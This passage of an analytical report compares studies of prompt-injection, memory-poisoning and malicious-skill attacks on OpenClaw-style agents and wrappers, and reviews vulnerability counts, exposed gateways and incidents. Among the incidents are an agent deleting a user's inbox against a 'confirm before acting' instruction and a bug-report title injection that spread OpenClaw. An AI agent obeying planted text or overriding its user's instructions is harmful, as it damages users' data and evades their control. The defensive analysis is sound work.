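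The choice of model seems to matter more than the researchers' conclusion suggests. They repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models and judged that the choice of model had negligible impact on a substantial part of the attacks. That fits the results for IronClaw, where seven attacks succeeded with Qwen and six with GPT-5.5. But on OpenClaw, all 16 attacks succeeded with Qwen, 11 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and five with GPT-5.5.

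The five successful attacks with GPT-5.5 are probably an underestimate, because the researchers did little to adapt their attacks to the new models. An attacker could reword a request that the model had refused, but NemoClaw blocks unlisted web pages however the request is worded. Pirch and colleagues ran NemoClaw only with Qwen, so their study didn't measure how much protection the wrapper adds to a model that already refuses most of these requests.

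### Changing the model, then the framework

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) separates the two influences more directly. It compares OpenClaw with five related products: AutoClaw from Zhipu AI, QClaw from Tencent, KimiClaw from Moonshot AI, MaxClaw from MiniMax and ArkClaw from Volcano Engine. The researchers, from Xidian University and the telecoms company China Unicom, wrote 205 test cases in 13 categories that follow the course of a break-in, from gathering information to stealing data and disrupting the business.

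All six agents tested had serious weaknesses. Attacks that gathered information succeeded more than 65% of the time on average, probably because administrators also routinely list a network's machines or a system's accounts. Later stages of an attack failed more often, but an attacker who already has the list of accounts is better placed to attempt them.

Two comparisons change one thing at a time:

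| What changed | Kind of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in OpenClaw, from GPT-5.4 Mini to Kimi K2.5 | Sending data out | 0% | 20.0% |
| Same | Obtaining outside tools or resources for an attack | 0% | 14.3% |
| Framework around Kimi K2.5, from OpenClaw to KimiClaw | Moving to other machines | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Same | Obtaining outside tools or resources for an attack | 14.3% | 57.1% |

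GPT-5.4 Mini refused most of the openly dangerous requests, but 71.4% of the information-gathering attacks succeeded. Kimi K2.5 was more likely to comply with harmful requests presented as debugging or permission checks. The categories average about 16 cases each, so a few cases can change a percentage substantially. The rates of 8.3% and 66.7% would correspond to one and eight successes out of 12, although a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

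The second comparison shows that adding a layer around OpenClaw can make it less safe. KimiClaw is a wrapper that connects Moonshot's website to an OpenClaw gateway and adds a remote terminal and file transfer. It also blocks messages that contain certain sensitive words, but this evidently didn't make up for the extra access.

A careful model may not make up for weaknesses in the agent software around it. Attacks on QClaw, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded in 85.7% of the credential cases and 80.0% of the data exfiltration cases. The published comparisons don't include the same model in plain OpenClaw, so they don't show how much Tencent's changes contributed to these results.

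### An approval layer

In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (March 2026), Shan, Xin and colleagues measured OpenClaw's defence rates before and after adding an approval layer they had built. They tried 47 attacks with each of six models. The layer lets known safe commands through, compares the rest with 35 patterns of suspicious behaviour, and looks for disguised intent. In the strict mode they tested, a person must approve anything of medium risk or higher.

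| Model | Blocked without the layer | Blocked with the layer | Extra attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% | 2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% | 1 |

Every model did better with the layer, but most of the protection in the "after" column was present without it. Without the layer, 156 attacks got past the six models in total. The layer caught 18 of them, about 12%. A company using DeepSeek V3.2 would have gained far more protection by changing models than by adding the layer.

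Even 12% may overstate the layer's benefit. The researchers calculated each "after" figure by adding the newly blocked attacks to the original total, so their method could not show the layer making a result worse. They also did not test it with real human operators, which they leave to future work. Their figures show how often the layer stepped in, but a tired employee would approve some of the dangerous requests it flagged. The researchers do not report how often the layer interrupts harmless commands, although strict mode presumably interrupts many.

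According to Shan and colleagues, the most critical weakness is in stopping attempts to reach files outside the agent's workspace. On average, the defences blocked only 17% of these attacks, and Claude Opus 4.6 blocked one of the three. A request to open a file looks ordinary, and the command doesn't show when a link in the workspace leads to a file outside it. The kernel resolves the link to the actual file, so companies should enforce file access limits in the kernel, as OpenShell does with Landlock.

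### OpenClaw's own controls

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw's built-in controls against an attack that gets an agent to rewrite its own instruction file, runs a harmful program the next time the agent starts, and spreads itself to other agents. The researchers used OpenClaw version 2026.3.12 on an isolated network and tested the defences with four models.

The tests began with written warnings of the kind that users share online. Without any warning, the whole attack succeeded 65% of the time. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%, and adding a rule that outside content is data, not instructions, reduced it to 53%. The most specific warning, which told the agent never to change its own files at an outsider's request, reduced it to 37%. Often the model read the warning and the attacker's text in the same file, gave them equal weight and followed whichever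 was more concrete.

Two controls outside the model did much better:

| Stage of the attack | Neither control | Shell commands restricted | Sandbox on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent rewrites its instruction file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Harmful program runs | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent passes the attack on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

The researchers count an attack as successful overall only if it completes all three stages, so the overall success rate was zero under both controls. But OpenClaw changes files through a separate tool, so restricting shell commands left the agent infected and still spreading the attack. An administrator who looked only at the overall rate would wrongly think that this restriction had solved the problem.

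The sandbox's design guaranteed that the attacker's text never reached the real instruction file, because tools ran in a temporary container and OpenClaw discarded their file changes at the end of the session. Discarding every change presumably also loses useful notes, such as the fact that a supplier always invoices in two parts, but the researchers didn't measure this loss.

Few people seem to use this control. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub. None enabled the sandbox and three restricted commands. Fifty-one required a login to the gateway, but a login does nothing against an attack that arrives in an ordinary message. People who publish their settings aren't a representative sample of companies.

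### Newer tests of NemoClaw

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (June 2026), Niu, Qu and colleagues report a much larger study than the Berlin one. They ran 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw (a variant of OpenClaw with extra defences), using five models on each. They planted fake passwords and keys with unique markings, then searched nine places where these might turn up, including replies, outgoing messages, memory and logs. They searched with ordinary code, so they didn't need a second model to judge the results.

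| Kind of attack | Tasks | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills and plugins | 100 | 68.0% | 64.2% | 24.8% |
| Tampering with memory or settings | 60 | 55.7% | 53.3% | 45.3% |
| Leaking credentials | 146 | 42.6% | 42.6% | 30.5% |
| Instructions planted in documents | 100 | 53.6% | 51.6% | 45.0% |
| All tasks | 406 | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

By these figures, NemoClaw adds almost nothing to OpenClaw's security, but the test gave it little chance to do better. The fake credentials were in the agent's own project files, which it was allowed to read. The outgoing mail and documents went to a simulated Google Workspace that recorded each command in a local file, so an egress policy would have had no outside connection to block. The only addition to OpenClaw that Niu and colleagues credit to NemoClaw is running the gateway and the tools under different user accounts.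 The test therefore mostly measured leaks through permitted tools rather than the effect of OpenShell's network rules.

SeClaw's lead comes largely from leaving out features. Malicious plugins, which run inside the gateway without involving the model, succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw but never on SeClaw. SeClaw prevents these attacks by not loading plugins that come with skills, so a company that needs such plugins can't have this protection.

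The extra defences helped some models but not others. With GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded 69.7% of the time on both OpenClaw and NemoClaw, but 21.9% on SeClaw. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was between 20% and 22% on all three. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, planted instructions worked 58.0% of the time on OpenClaw and 71.0% on SeClaw. The researchers attribute the higher rate on SeClaw partly to its tools, which require the model to fill in fixed fields, sometimes with a real password that it would otherwise have left out.

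Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't the safest model in every test either. On NemoClaw, it ran a skill's malicious helper script more often than GPT-5.4 did, apparently because it was better at carrying out the user's request.

In October, Li and colleagues published a test that also counts completed tasks. They had a model write attacks and build the mock websites and files for them, then kept 330 cases. In 150 cases, the attack uses outside content to plant something in the agent's lasting files, such as its memory or skills. Another 150 start with harmful text already in those files and test whether the agent acts on it. The remaining 30 are ordinary prompt injections.

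NemoClaw didn't work with Gemini in this test, so the published averages cover different models for different agents. The averages below use only the three models that ran on all five agents: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Agent | Planting succeeded | Tasks completed | Planted text caused harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 69.3% | 77.1% | 68.2% | 70.9% |
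| Nanobot | 62.5% | 78.0% | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| NemoClaw | 56.2% | 74.0% | 50.9% | 53.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 31.1% | 70.0% | 34.2% | 58.4% |
| SeClaw | 11.8% | 48.4% | 9.6% | 47.1% |

NemoClaw looks better here than in June. It reduced successful planting by 13 percentage points and useful work by only three. In the second set, however, harmful actions and completed tasks both fell by 17 points. Some of that apparent protection may come from the agent failing more often at any task, including the attacker's. Nearly all of the improvement came with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, NemoClaw's attack success rates were within two points of OpenClaw's.

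OpenClaw and NemoClaw both use a sandbox, but more than half of the planting attempts got through NemoClaw, while OpenClaw's sandbox stopped every attempt by the self-spreading attack to change the instruction file. This is probably because OpenClaw's sandbox kept the real instruction file out of the tools' reach, whereas NemoClaw runs the whole agent, including its lasting files, in the sandbox and makes its working folder writable. In Li and colleagues' test, the file that describes the agent's character was the easiest text file to poison, with success rates of 71.1% on OpenClaw and 66.7% on NemoClaw. Making the instruction files read-only and leaving only a notes file writable would probably protect the agent better than the default settings.

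These percentages don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed, because Li and colleagues kept a case only if the attack had already worked in a trial run on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. This selection makes OpenClaw look worse than the other agents. Two of the researchers list NVIDIA as an affiliation, which makes it less likely that they treated NemoClaw unfairly. The lab that released the test also develops SeClaw, but Niu and colleagues found SeClaw ahead as well.

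### What each design can show

| Test | What it shows well | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pirch and colleagues | Which barriers hold in a default installation | Few trials, and one model for NemoClaw |
| Wang and colleagues | How model and framework affect each other | Small categories, and no security wrapper |
| Shan and colleagues | What an approval layer adds to each model | No real approvers |
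| Zhang and colleagues | Which built-in control stops each stage of an attack | One family of attacks |
| Niu and colleagues | Where credentials leak, across many models | No outside connections for an egress policy to block |
| Li and colleagues | The trade between safety and useful work | Cases that had already beaten OpenClaw |

Most of these tests used software that has since changed. The spring tests used OpenClaw versions from March and April, before version 2.0 came out in August. Pirch and colleagues tested a lightly repaired copy of NemoClaw 0.0.19 and reported their findings to all four projects, so the developers may have fixed some of the flaws. NVIDIA has also reorganised OpenShell and changed NemoClaw's default destinations. The models tested are older than those a company would choose today, and newer ones may refuse more of these attacks.

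Weaknesses in the basic design, such as the shared message list and editable memory files, have probably lasted longer. OpenClaw's sandbox was still off by default in August.

The Airlock study measured the speed of OpenShell alone, but not its resistance to attack. OpenClaw Enterprise seems to have no published attack test, which is unsurprising because it became available for pilots only at the end of September.

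The tests also only partly cover the harms that would worry an accounts department. Niu and colleagues included a simulated calendar, mailbox and document store, but mostly counted leaked passwords and keys, so a stolen contract price or a deleted delivery date would not have counted as a leak. Their planted documents come closer to those accounting harms. Some changed a "reject" to an "accept", some made the agent send a draft that the user had only wanted to save, and others replaced the target the user had named with a different one. Li and colleagues' mock websites include mail, shared drives and calendars, but their headline rates combine these with many other settings.

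None of the six tests in the table reports a rate for misdirected payments. The payment studies tested attacks on shopping agents without a security wrapper, so there is no published figure for how often a wrapped OpenClaw agent would send the 4,800 euros to a forger. A company could measure this before going live by connecting the assistant to a bank's test system, giving it genuine and forged invoices, and checking the account number on every payment it prepares.

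## Evidence from vulnerabilities, incidents and pilots

Reports on OpenClaw's security in real use often mix up four things:

- A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody could exploit, such as a mistake in the gateway's login code.
- An exposed system is one that strangers can reach over the internet, whether or not they can get in.
- An incident is something harmful that really happened, such as a stranger reading the contract.
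- A measured loss is the harm from an incident after somebody has added it up, such as 4,800 euros in a forger's account.

Public reports on OpenClaw cover hundreds of vulnerabilities, tens of thousands of exposed systems and a few well-documented incidents. There seems to be no reliable figure for losses.

### OpenClaw's vulnerability record

One of the first serious flaws in OpenClaw let a malicious web page take over the agent on a visitor's computer. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the page could extract the gateway's access token, connect to the gateway, disable its safety controls and run commands. Keeping the gateway off the internet didn't help, because the victim's browser made the connection. The developers released a fix in late January 2026, a few days before the flaw became public on 3 February. The university knew of no confirmed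 widespread exploitation.

OpenClaw's own sandbox would have given little protection, because the attacker controlled the program that turns it on. A wrapper around the whole agent, such as OpenShell, would presumably have kept enforcing its limits.

The number of known flaws then rose quickly. AKAOMA's *openclaw CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* (2026) listed five CVE records (numbered entries in a public catalogue of software flaws) by 15 February. A month later, the security company CertiK (2026) counted more than 100 CVE records and more than 280 advisories (notices that a project publishes on GitHub about its own flaws). OpenClaw had published 535 advisories by the end of April.

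These counts disagree partly because they use different units, since a flaw can have an advisory without a CVE record. They also cover different products. An undated tracker from Radical Notion lists 680 CVE records for everything under the OpenClaw name, including the skill marketplace and the Windows software. Radical Notion's *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* lists 401 for the main package alone. Some lists, such as Corgea's, also include advisories marked as duplicates. It is therefore true that OpenClaw has "hundreds of vulnerabilities", but two totals are only worth comparing if they count the same thing.

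None of the 680 records appears in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. This is somewhat reassuring, although the catalogue can't include attacks that nobody noticed. Eleven of the 401 have a public exploit, meaning working instructions or code for an attack.

### Weakness or openness

OpenClaw's developers argue that the long list of advisories shows how closely people are watching the project. By their count, they received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April and closed 746 (57%) as invalid. They compare their situation to that of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers stopped paying for bug reports in January after receiving too many plausible but worthless ones. They also say that a published flaw in OpenClaw is a "career trophy" for whoever finds it, and that the program became safer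 quickly because they worked in the open.

AISLE, a company that uses an AI system to look for flaws, reported that its system took a couple of weeks to find 15 of the first 73 disclosed vulnerabilities. When flaws can be found this quickly, the number of reports depends on how many people are searching as well as how many flaws there are. A closed product with the same flaws might have far fewer public reports.

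But the 57% depends on what OpenClaw's developers accept as a vulnerability. Their security policy excludes prompt injection, exposure to the public internet and any use that the documentation advises against. The developers also close many reports of one user reaching another's data on a shared gateway. The hidden line in the supplier's invoice is prompt injection, so it would not count even if it worked every time. Some of the reports marked "invalid" may therefore still matter to an accounts department.

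The types of flaw also reflect worse on OpenClaw than the developers' argument suggests. Radical Notion's most common categories are incorrect and missing authorization, where a program checks permissions wrongly or not at all. CertiK traces the problem to OpenClaw's original design, which assumed a trusted local environment. These flaws affect control over who may give the agent orders, which a company has to be able to rely on.

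An outside audit is better evidence than either side's count. The security consultancy Trail of Bits examined OpenClaw under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative, and the project reported the results in September. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), the auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, with two rated high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. The developers fixed all those they could act on.

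Some of the auditors' findings are directly relevant to the earlier advice about permissions and approvals. OpenClaw did not always carry permissions from one step of a request to the next. It sometimes checked one resource and then used another, so an agent might pass the check for a harmless file and then open a restricted contract. The auditors also found that long-running work needs repeated permission checks, because otherwise an agent can keep using access that an administrator has revoked.

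The audit suggests that OpenClaw's code has improved since the spring, though an auditor with limited time can't find everything. The audit did not change the default settings. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, criticises version 2.0 for storing protected credentials unencrypted on disk and for shipping with its sandbox off. Counts of vulnerabilities omit both because the developers chose them deliberately.

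The maintainers told GitHub that users complained when restrictions on the agent's workspace were tightened, while looser ones risked security incidents. Their caution with defaults is understandable for a program that mostly serves individuals, but a company should expect to change the defaults itself.

### Counting exposed gateways

Someone who can reach a gateway and log in as its owner can give the agent orders directly, without hiding them in an invoice. By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and the documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. Many owners made their gateways reachable from the internet anyway. The main public counts of these exposed gateways come from Censys and SecurityScorecard, two companies that scan the internet.

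| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 instances |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses |
| Later in February | SecurityScorecard | 135,000 instances |
| 31 March | Censys data, searched by the security site CyberDesserts | 63,070 instances |

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes the first count. Censys looked for web pages with "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" in the title, which use two of the program's earlier names, so it may have missed installations that already used the name OpenClaw. The total had grown from about 1,000 in less than a week. Most of these pages still required a token, so a stranger could see the login page but not use the agent.

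SecurityScorecard's first count of exposed OpenClaw instances was soon out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* noted that the number was still rising. The scan produced separate counts of addresses and instances because one address can host several instances. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that 12,812 instances had flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 instances to earlier breach activity, but that link doesn't show that anyone got in through OpenClaw.

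CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) compares the last two rows and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% as owners responded to warnings. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the two figures come from different companies, and the March count is 57% higher than SecurityScorecard's first figure. The count from Censys data nearly tripled between January and March, although the two counts used different searches. Exposure clearly grew in the winter, but it is uncertain whether it fell afterwards.

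CyberDesserts notes that such scans miss agents whose owners have closed the gateway's port, even though these agents keep their permissions and may still share a machine with a database. Scans that look only for software that identifies itself by name also find far fewer installations than scans that look for typical features of its responses.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester who also handles security for the OpenClaw project, found hundreds of exposed gateways in a quick search. Relatively few of the exposed gateways may have been completely open. Krebs on Security (2026) reports O'Reilly's warning that outsiders could read a misconfigured gateway's whole settings file, including every password and key the agent used. They could also send messages as the owner, read months of private conversations and change what the owner saw. Data stolen through the agent's existing connections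 would look like normal traffic.

Attackers look for these systems. According to CyberDesserts, the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 IP addresses probing OpenClaw's usual port on 31 March and classified 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs also use that port, so some of the probes may have been aimed at them. SANS Internet Storm Center, which runs decoy machines to observe attackers, recorded 52 requests that mentioned OpenClaw or other AI products between 10 March and 13 April. Neither set of figures is evidence of a successful break-in.

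A gateway for the finance assistant should be off the public internet and require individual logins. An egress policy controls only where the agent connects, so it can't stop an intruder from connecting to the gateway. Running the commands in a sandbox protects the gateway's machine from some of them, but an intruder with the owner's access can still tell the assistant to read the contract and send it out.

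### Counting malicious skills

The figures for skills vary even more than those for gateways because researchers count different faults. VirusTotal's "hundreds" were skills it considered malicious, while Cisco's 26% were skills with at least one vulnerability. CyberDesserts, citing the security company Snyk, reports a prompt injection risk in 36% of available skills. A legitimate skill that fetches web pages could easily carry such a risk.

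United Nations University's *Multi-User OpenClaw* (2026) states that 12% of the skills in the ClawHub marketplace contained malicious code, but it doesn't identify who counted them. The figure may be right for a particular date and sample, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that a newly installed skill is malicious, because marketplaces remove the malicious skills they detect and attackers add new ones.

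Detectors also miss some malicious skills. Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners in another marketplace, skills.sh. A count based on such tools may be too low, while a count of every risky feature overstates how many authors mean harm. The few skills the accounts department installs matter more to it than either count. An administrator can read those skills, pin their versions and run them in a sandbox with no payroll files or direct internet connection.

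### A deleted inbox

In the best-known mail incident, which involved no attacker, OpenClaw began mass-deleting messages from the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs AI safety work at Meta. Krebs on Security reports that Yue had told the agent to "confirm before acting". Yue tried to stop it from a phone, but this didn't work, and Yue had to run to the computer, a Mac mini.

A token that let the agent read mail but not delete it would have prevented the deletions. So would ordinary code that required approval for each deletion, as long as it covered every tool that could delete mail. A cap of, say, ten deletions a day would have limited the damage. Yue's instruction was only text, which the model could fail to follow.

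Most of the other controls would not have stopped the deletions. The agent was allowed to use the mail account, so a sandbox and an egress policy would both have let the requests through, and credential brokering would have added the real credential to each one. There were no hidden instructions for a filter to detect.

The incident also shows why a company needs a way to stop an agent without relying on the agent itself. Revoking the agent's token at the mail provider, even from a phone, would probably have stopped the deletions, whereas a chat message could work only if the model interrupted what it was already doing. An accounts department could write down the steps for revoking each credential and try them once before the agent starts work.

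### An installation nobody asked for

A second incident began with a prompt injection against a different agent. Cline is an AI coding assistant whose developers had set up another AI model, Claude, to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by filing a report. Krebs on Security describes the attack from an analysis by the security firm grith.ai:

1. On 28 January, an attacker filed a report whose title looked like a note about performance. The title contained an instruction to install a package from a particular GitHub repository.
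2. The attacker exploited several further vulnerabilities to get a malicious package into Cline's nightly release process.
3. Cline's release process published the result as an official update.
4. The update installed OpenClaw, with full access to the system, on thousands of computers whose owners had not agreed to it.

Cline's developers could have broken this chain in several places. They could have let only trusted people trigger the model, or blocked it from installing anything after it had read a stranger's text. They could also have prevented the system that sorted bug reports from accessing the release process and its credentials. A list of permitted hosts would have been too coarse, because the system needed access to GitHub to handle reports, but limiting it to Cline's own repository might have blocked the download.

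NemoClaw would not have helped on the victims' computers, because it confines only the copy of OpenClaw that it starts, and this copy started outside it. Scanning ClawHub skills would not have helped either, since the program arrived through an update to Cline, which the victims already trusted. A company that lets only approved programs run on its computers would have had a good chance of blocking the installation. Running Cline in a sandbox would have limited what its update could install.

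Thousands of unwanted installations are a serious incident, but Krebs on Security gives no figure for stolen data or money. The account of Yue's inbox doesn't give the number of messages permanently lost. This lack of figures is only weak evidence that losses are small, because companies rarely publish such incidents and a contract sent out through a permitted mail account looks like ordinary business.

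### Flaws in the wrappers themselves

NemoClaw, OpenShell and OpenClaw Enterprise seem to have no comparable public record of vulnerabilities. Radical Notion does not include OpenClaw Enterprise among the products with the most CVE records under the OpenClaw name. The clearest evidence of weaknesses in NemoClaw is still the Berlin study, in which 11 of 16 attacks succeeded.

Having few reported vulnerabilities doesn't show that software this new is safe. OpenClaw had five CVE records in mid-February and more than 100 a month later, largely because many more people had started looking for vulnerabilities. Few people have had reason to examine OpenClaw Enterprise yet.

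Wrappers can also contain the kinds of error that Trail of Bits found in OpenClaw. OpenShell has to match a requested destination against a list and then connect to exactly that destination. OpenClaw Enterprise has to track which group an agent belongs to through many steps. A mistake in either could remove the protection from every agent at once. An audit of OpenClaw doesn't cover the wrapper, so a buyer should ask for an outside audit of the wrapper too.

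### What the pilots reported

Red Hat and OpenAI both run pilots of OpenClaw Enterprise. Lin reports that OpenAI's agents have full access to codebases and plugins, and quotes an employee, RJ Marsan, about one called Androidclaw. It answers questions in the team's chat channels and can access the code, its history and the system logs. When someone reports a fault, Androidclaw can find the cause, write a fix, attach a video as evidence and merge the fix into the product.

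Marsan's account suggests that the agent is useful and that OpenAI trusts it with a lot of authority, but this praise comes from an employee of the company that started the project. Lin's announcement gives no incident rates, numbers of blocked actions or costs, and no results from Red Hat's pilot.

The experience may not carry over to an accounts department. Programmers keep every version of their code and can reverse a bad change, often within minutes, but a payment to a forger is much harder to undo. Androidclaw's users can also judge its work, whereas an accountant can't easily tell that an agent has read a hidden line of text.

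OpenAI has also described how it secures its own persistent agents, which keep running between tasks. It combines trusted control-plane services, the sandbox from its coding agent Codex, automatic review, separate identities for agents, and monitoring. None of these measures alone would stop both a malicious skill and a deceived assistant, and combining them closely matches the advice in most research on these agents.

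Besides a list of its parts, a company that wants to copy this design would benefit most from knowing how many actions the automatic reviewers blocked, how many of those were harmless, and how many bad actions people discovered later. The number of blocked actions could mislead on its own, because a high count might mean that the reviewers are stopping attacks or that they are blocking harmless actions.

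The United Nations University reported that its shared deployment had 300 to 400 registered users by spring 2026 and that infrastructure cost less than $450 a month, or at most $1.50 per registered user. The platform keeps the cost low by shutting down a workspace after 30 minutes without activity and restarting it when the user returns or a scheduled task is due. The total probably leaves out much of the cost of running models, since the university runs the shared model on its own hardware and users pay for other models through their own API keys.

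The platform's developers also run 93 automated tests of the isolation between users. They warn in the test file that any regression "means user data can leak across workspaces". Such tests are good at catching changes that accidentally remove a protection, but they don't measure what happens when an agent is deceived inside its own workspace. The university doesn't report incident rates or blocked actions.

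Workspaces can connect only to approved services, but users can add their own keys for Slack, Telegram and other services without asking an administrator. Each added key can create another route for files to leave that workspace. Allowing this is reasonable for people trying out an agent on files they don't mind losing. The university recommends the default set-up for employees on trusted infrastructure and advises stronger isolation for users who don't trust one another.

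### Employees who connect their own agents

A company can configure its finance assistant perfectly and still lose the contract through an agent it doesn't know about. An accountant might run OpenClaw on a home computer and connect it to the company mailbox to process invoices faster. That agent has the accountant's access but none of the company's sandboxes, egress rules or approvals.

ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), a summary of an article in The Hacker News, describes several ways in which personal agents get access to company accounts. A company can restrict each of them, but only partly:

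| How the agent gets access | What the company can do | What this misses |
|---|---|---|
| The employee approves a connection to mail or files | Require an administrator to approve new programs | Programs that an administrator approved for another purpose |
| The agent uses a password saved in its browser | Require a second login step on a company device | Sessions that the employee opens for the agent |
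| The employee gives the agent an API key | Issue keys that expire quickly, and revoke unused ones | Use of the key before it expires |
| The agent runs on the employee's computer | Allow only approved programs on company computers | Private computers |

Unapproved agents are hard to find. A company usually scans its own registered internet addresses, but CyberDesserts points out that such a scan won't find OpenClaw on an employee's private cloud account. Palo Alto Networks warns that even on company computers, an unapproved agent may be able to use access keys and read internal code before the security team knows it exists. The services that agents connect to can also look for them. Amazon blocked Meta's personal agent Muse because it did not identify itself as a bot, but an agent that uses an employee's browser can be hard to tell apart from the employee.

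Controls at the mail server, file store or bank still work, because they apply to every program that uses the account. If the bank accepts payments only to listed suppliers, neither the official assistant nor the accountant's private agent can pay a forger. If the accountant can open only the contracts for current suppliers, the agent is limited to those contracts too. NemoClaw's rules protect the company only from agents that run inside NemoClaw, so a company should put its most important limits on the accounts.

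## Is security what holds back adoption?

Employees who connect private agents to company accounts clearly want to use them. The developers of security wrappers go further and argue that companies would adopt these agents widely if they could secure them. Their argument has four premises:

1. These agents are most useful when they can use real accounts and files.
2. Organisations withhold that access.
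3. Security is the main reason they withhold it.
4. Better wrappers would therefore release adoption.

Lin makes most of this argument in the announcement of OpenClaw Enterprise. Organisations tell the foundation that they need a stronger common standard for security, safety and governance before they can adopt agents fully. As a result, Lin writes, the "default stance of IT in most organizations" is to ban platforms like OpenClaw, but the announcement gives no count of such bans.

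NVIDIA makes a similar case for NemoClaw. Computer Weekly reported Huang's argument that companies should govern everything an agent can reach, and NVIDIA offers NemoClaw as a way to do so. Docker, which makes container software, writes that security "sets the speed limit" for agents in companies. Sivesind (2026), in *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says*, also says the bottleneck is trust, not what the models can do.

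Nearly everyone who makes this argument would gain if companies believed it. The foundation wants organisations to run its platform, and Docker sells sandboxing. NVIDIA sells the processors that models run on, so it gains from every agent a company allows. Huang mentioned one user whose agent used 50 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) in a day, which would cost $50 at a dollar per million. These interests are a good reason to check each premise separately, though they don't make the argument wrong.

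### How much access an agent needs

Hanna Hajishirzi of the Allen Institute for AI said on Huang's conference panel that an agent needs access to sensitive corporate and personal data to be truly useful. Evidence from working agents partly supports this. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents that companies were using or piloting. Sixty-nine per cent of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data.

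But many of these agents could do little with the data by themselves. One team's agent investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers, but has no permission to change the running system. Sixty-eight per cent of the surveyed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Companies still find them worthwhile, and some teams said their agents finished the work ten times faster than people, even when the agents took minutes to respond.

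The premise is therefore stronger for read access than for permission to act. The finance assistant can't check an invoice without the contract, but it can save an accountant most of the work without permission to send money. Pan and colleagues studied only agents that companies had accepted, so they couldn't measure the value of the access that other companies refused. They also finished collecting data in November 2025, the month OpenClaw first appeared. Sixteen of the 20 teams in their study used workflows whose steps people had set in advance, whereas OpenClaw's model chooses its own steps.

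### What the bans cover

Several organisations banned or restricted OpenClaw in early 2026. In February, the South Korean internet companies Kakao, Naver and Danggeun told employees they were restricting its use, according to Financial News (2026). In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received warnings against installing it, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* contains the text of one firm's ban.

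| Organisation | What the restriction covers |
|---|---|
| Kakao | The internal network and work devices |
| Naver and Danggeun | Access and use inside the company |
| Chinese agencies, state companies and banks | Office computers, and for some employees also personal phones on the company's network |
| Some other Chinese bodies | Use without prior approval |
| CloudOne Digital | Company devices and systems, and personal devices with OpenClaw that connect to company resources |

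Kakao and CloudOne Digital both gave security as the reason for their bans. Kakao said it was protecting the company's information assets, and CloudOne Digital cited an "unacceptable security risk". The Star also describes a political concern in China about losing control over an important technology.

The bans are limited in scope, and the organisations involved see the risk as acceptable in some places but not in others. Digital Today reported that Kakao restricts OpenClaw on its own network but lets outside users connect it to Kakao's services, including a calendar, through its developer platform. While Beijing was issuing its warnings, local governments in cities such as Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies that build on OpenClaw.

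A company that bans OpenClaw may also be using other agents. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, 57% of respondents had agents in production, compared with 60% in Docker's *The State of Agentic AI Report*, though Docker says the technical staff it surveyed adopt agents earlier than the wider market. Pan and colleagues found that most of the teams they interviewed had written their own agent software, partly because company security policies prohibited certain outside code. Such a policy would keep OpenClaw out but still let the company give its own agent access to the same files.

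None of these surveys measured how many companies ban OpenClaw, so Lin's claim about "most organizations" remains unproven. It may well be true of the companies that talk to the foundation about security.

Some people object that bans don't hold back adoption because employees ignore them. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reports that OpenClaw use kept growing despite the warnings, and LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI* says staff adoption may be inevitable even if security chiefs disapprove. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which a security vendor commissioned, describes agents as widespread and decentralised.

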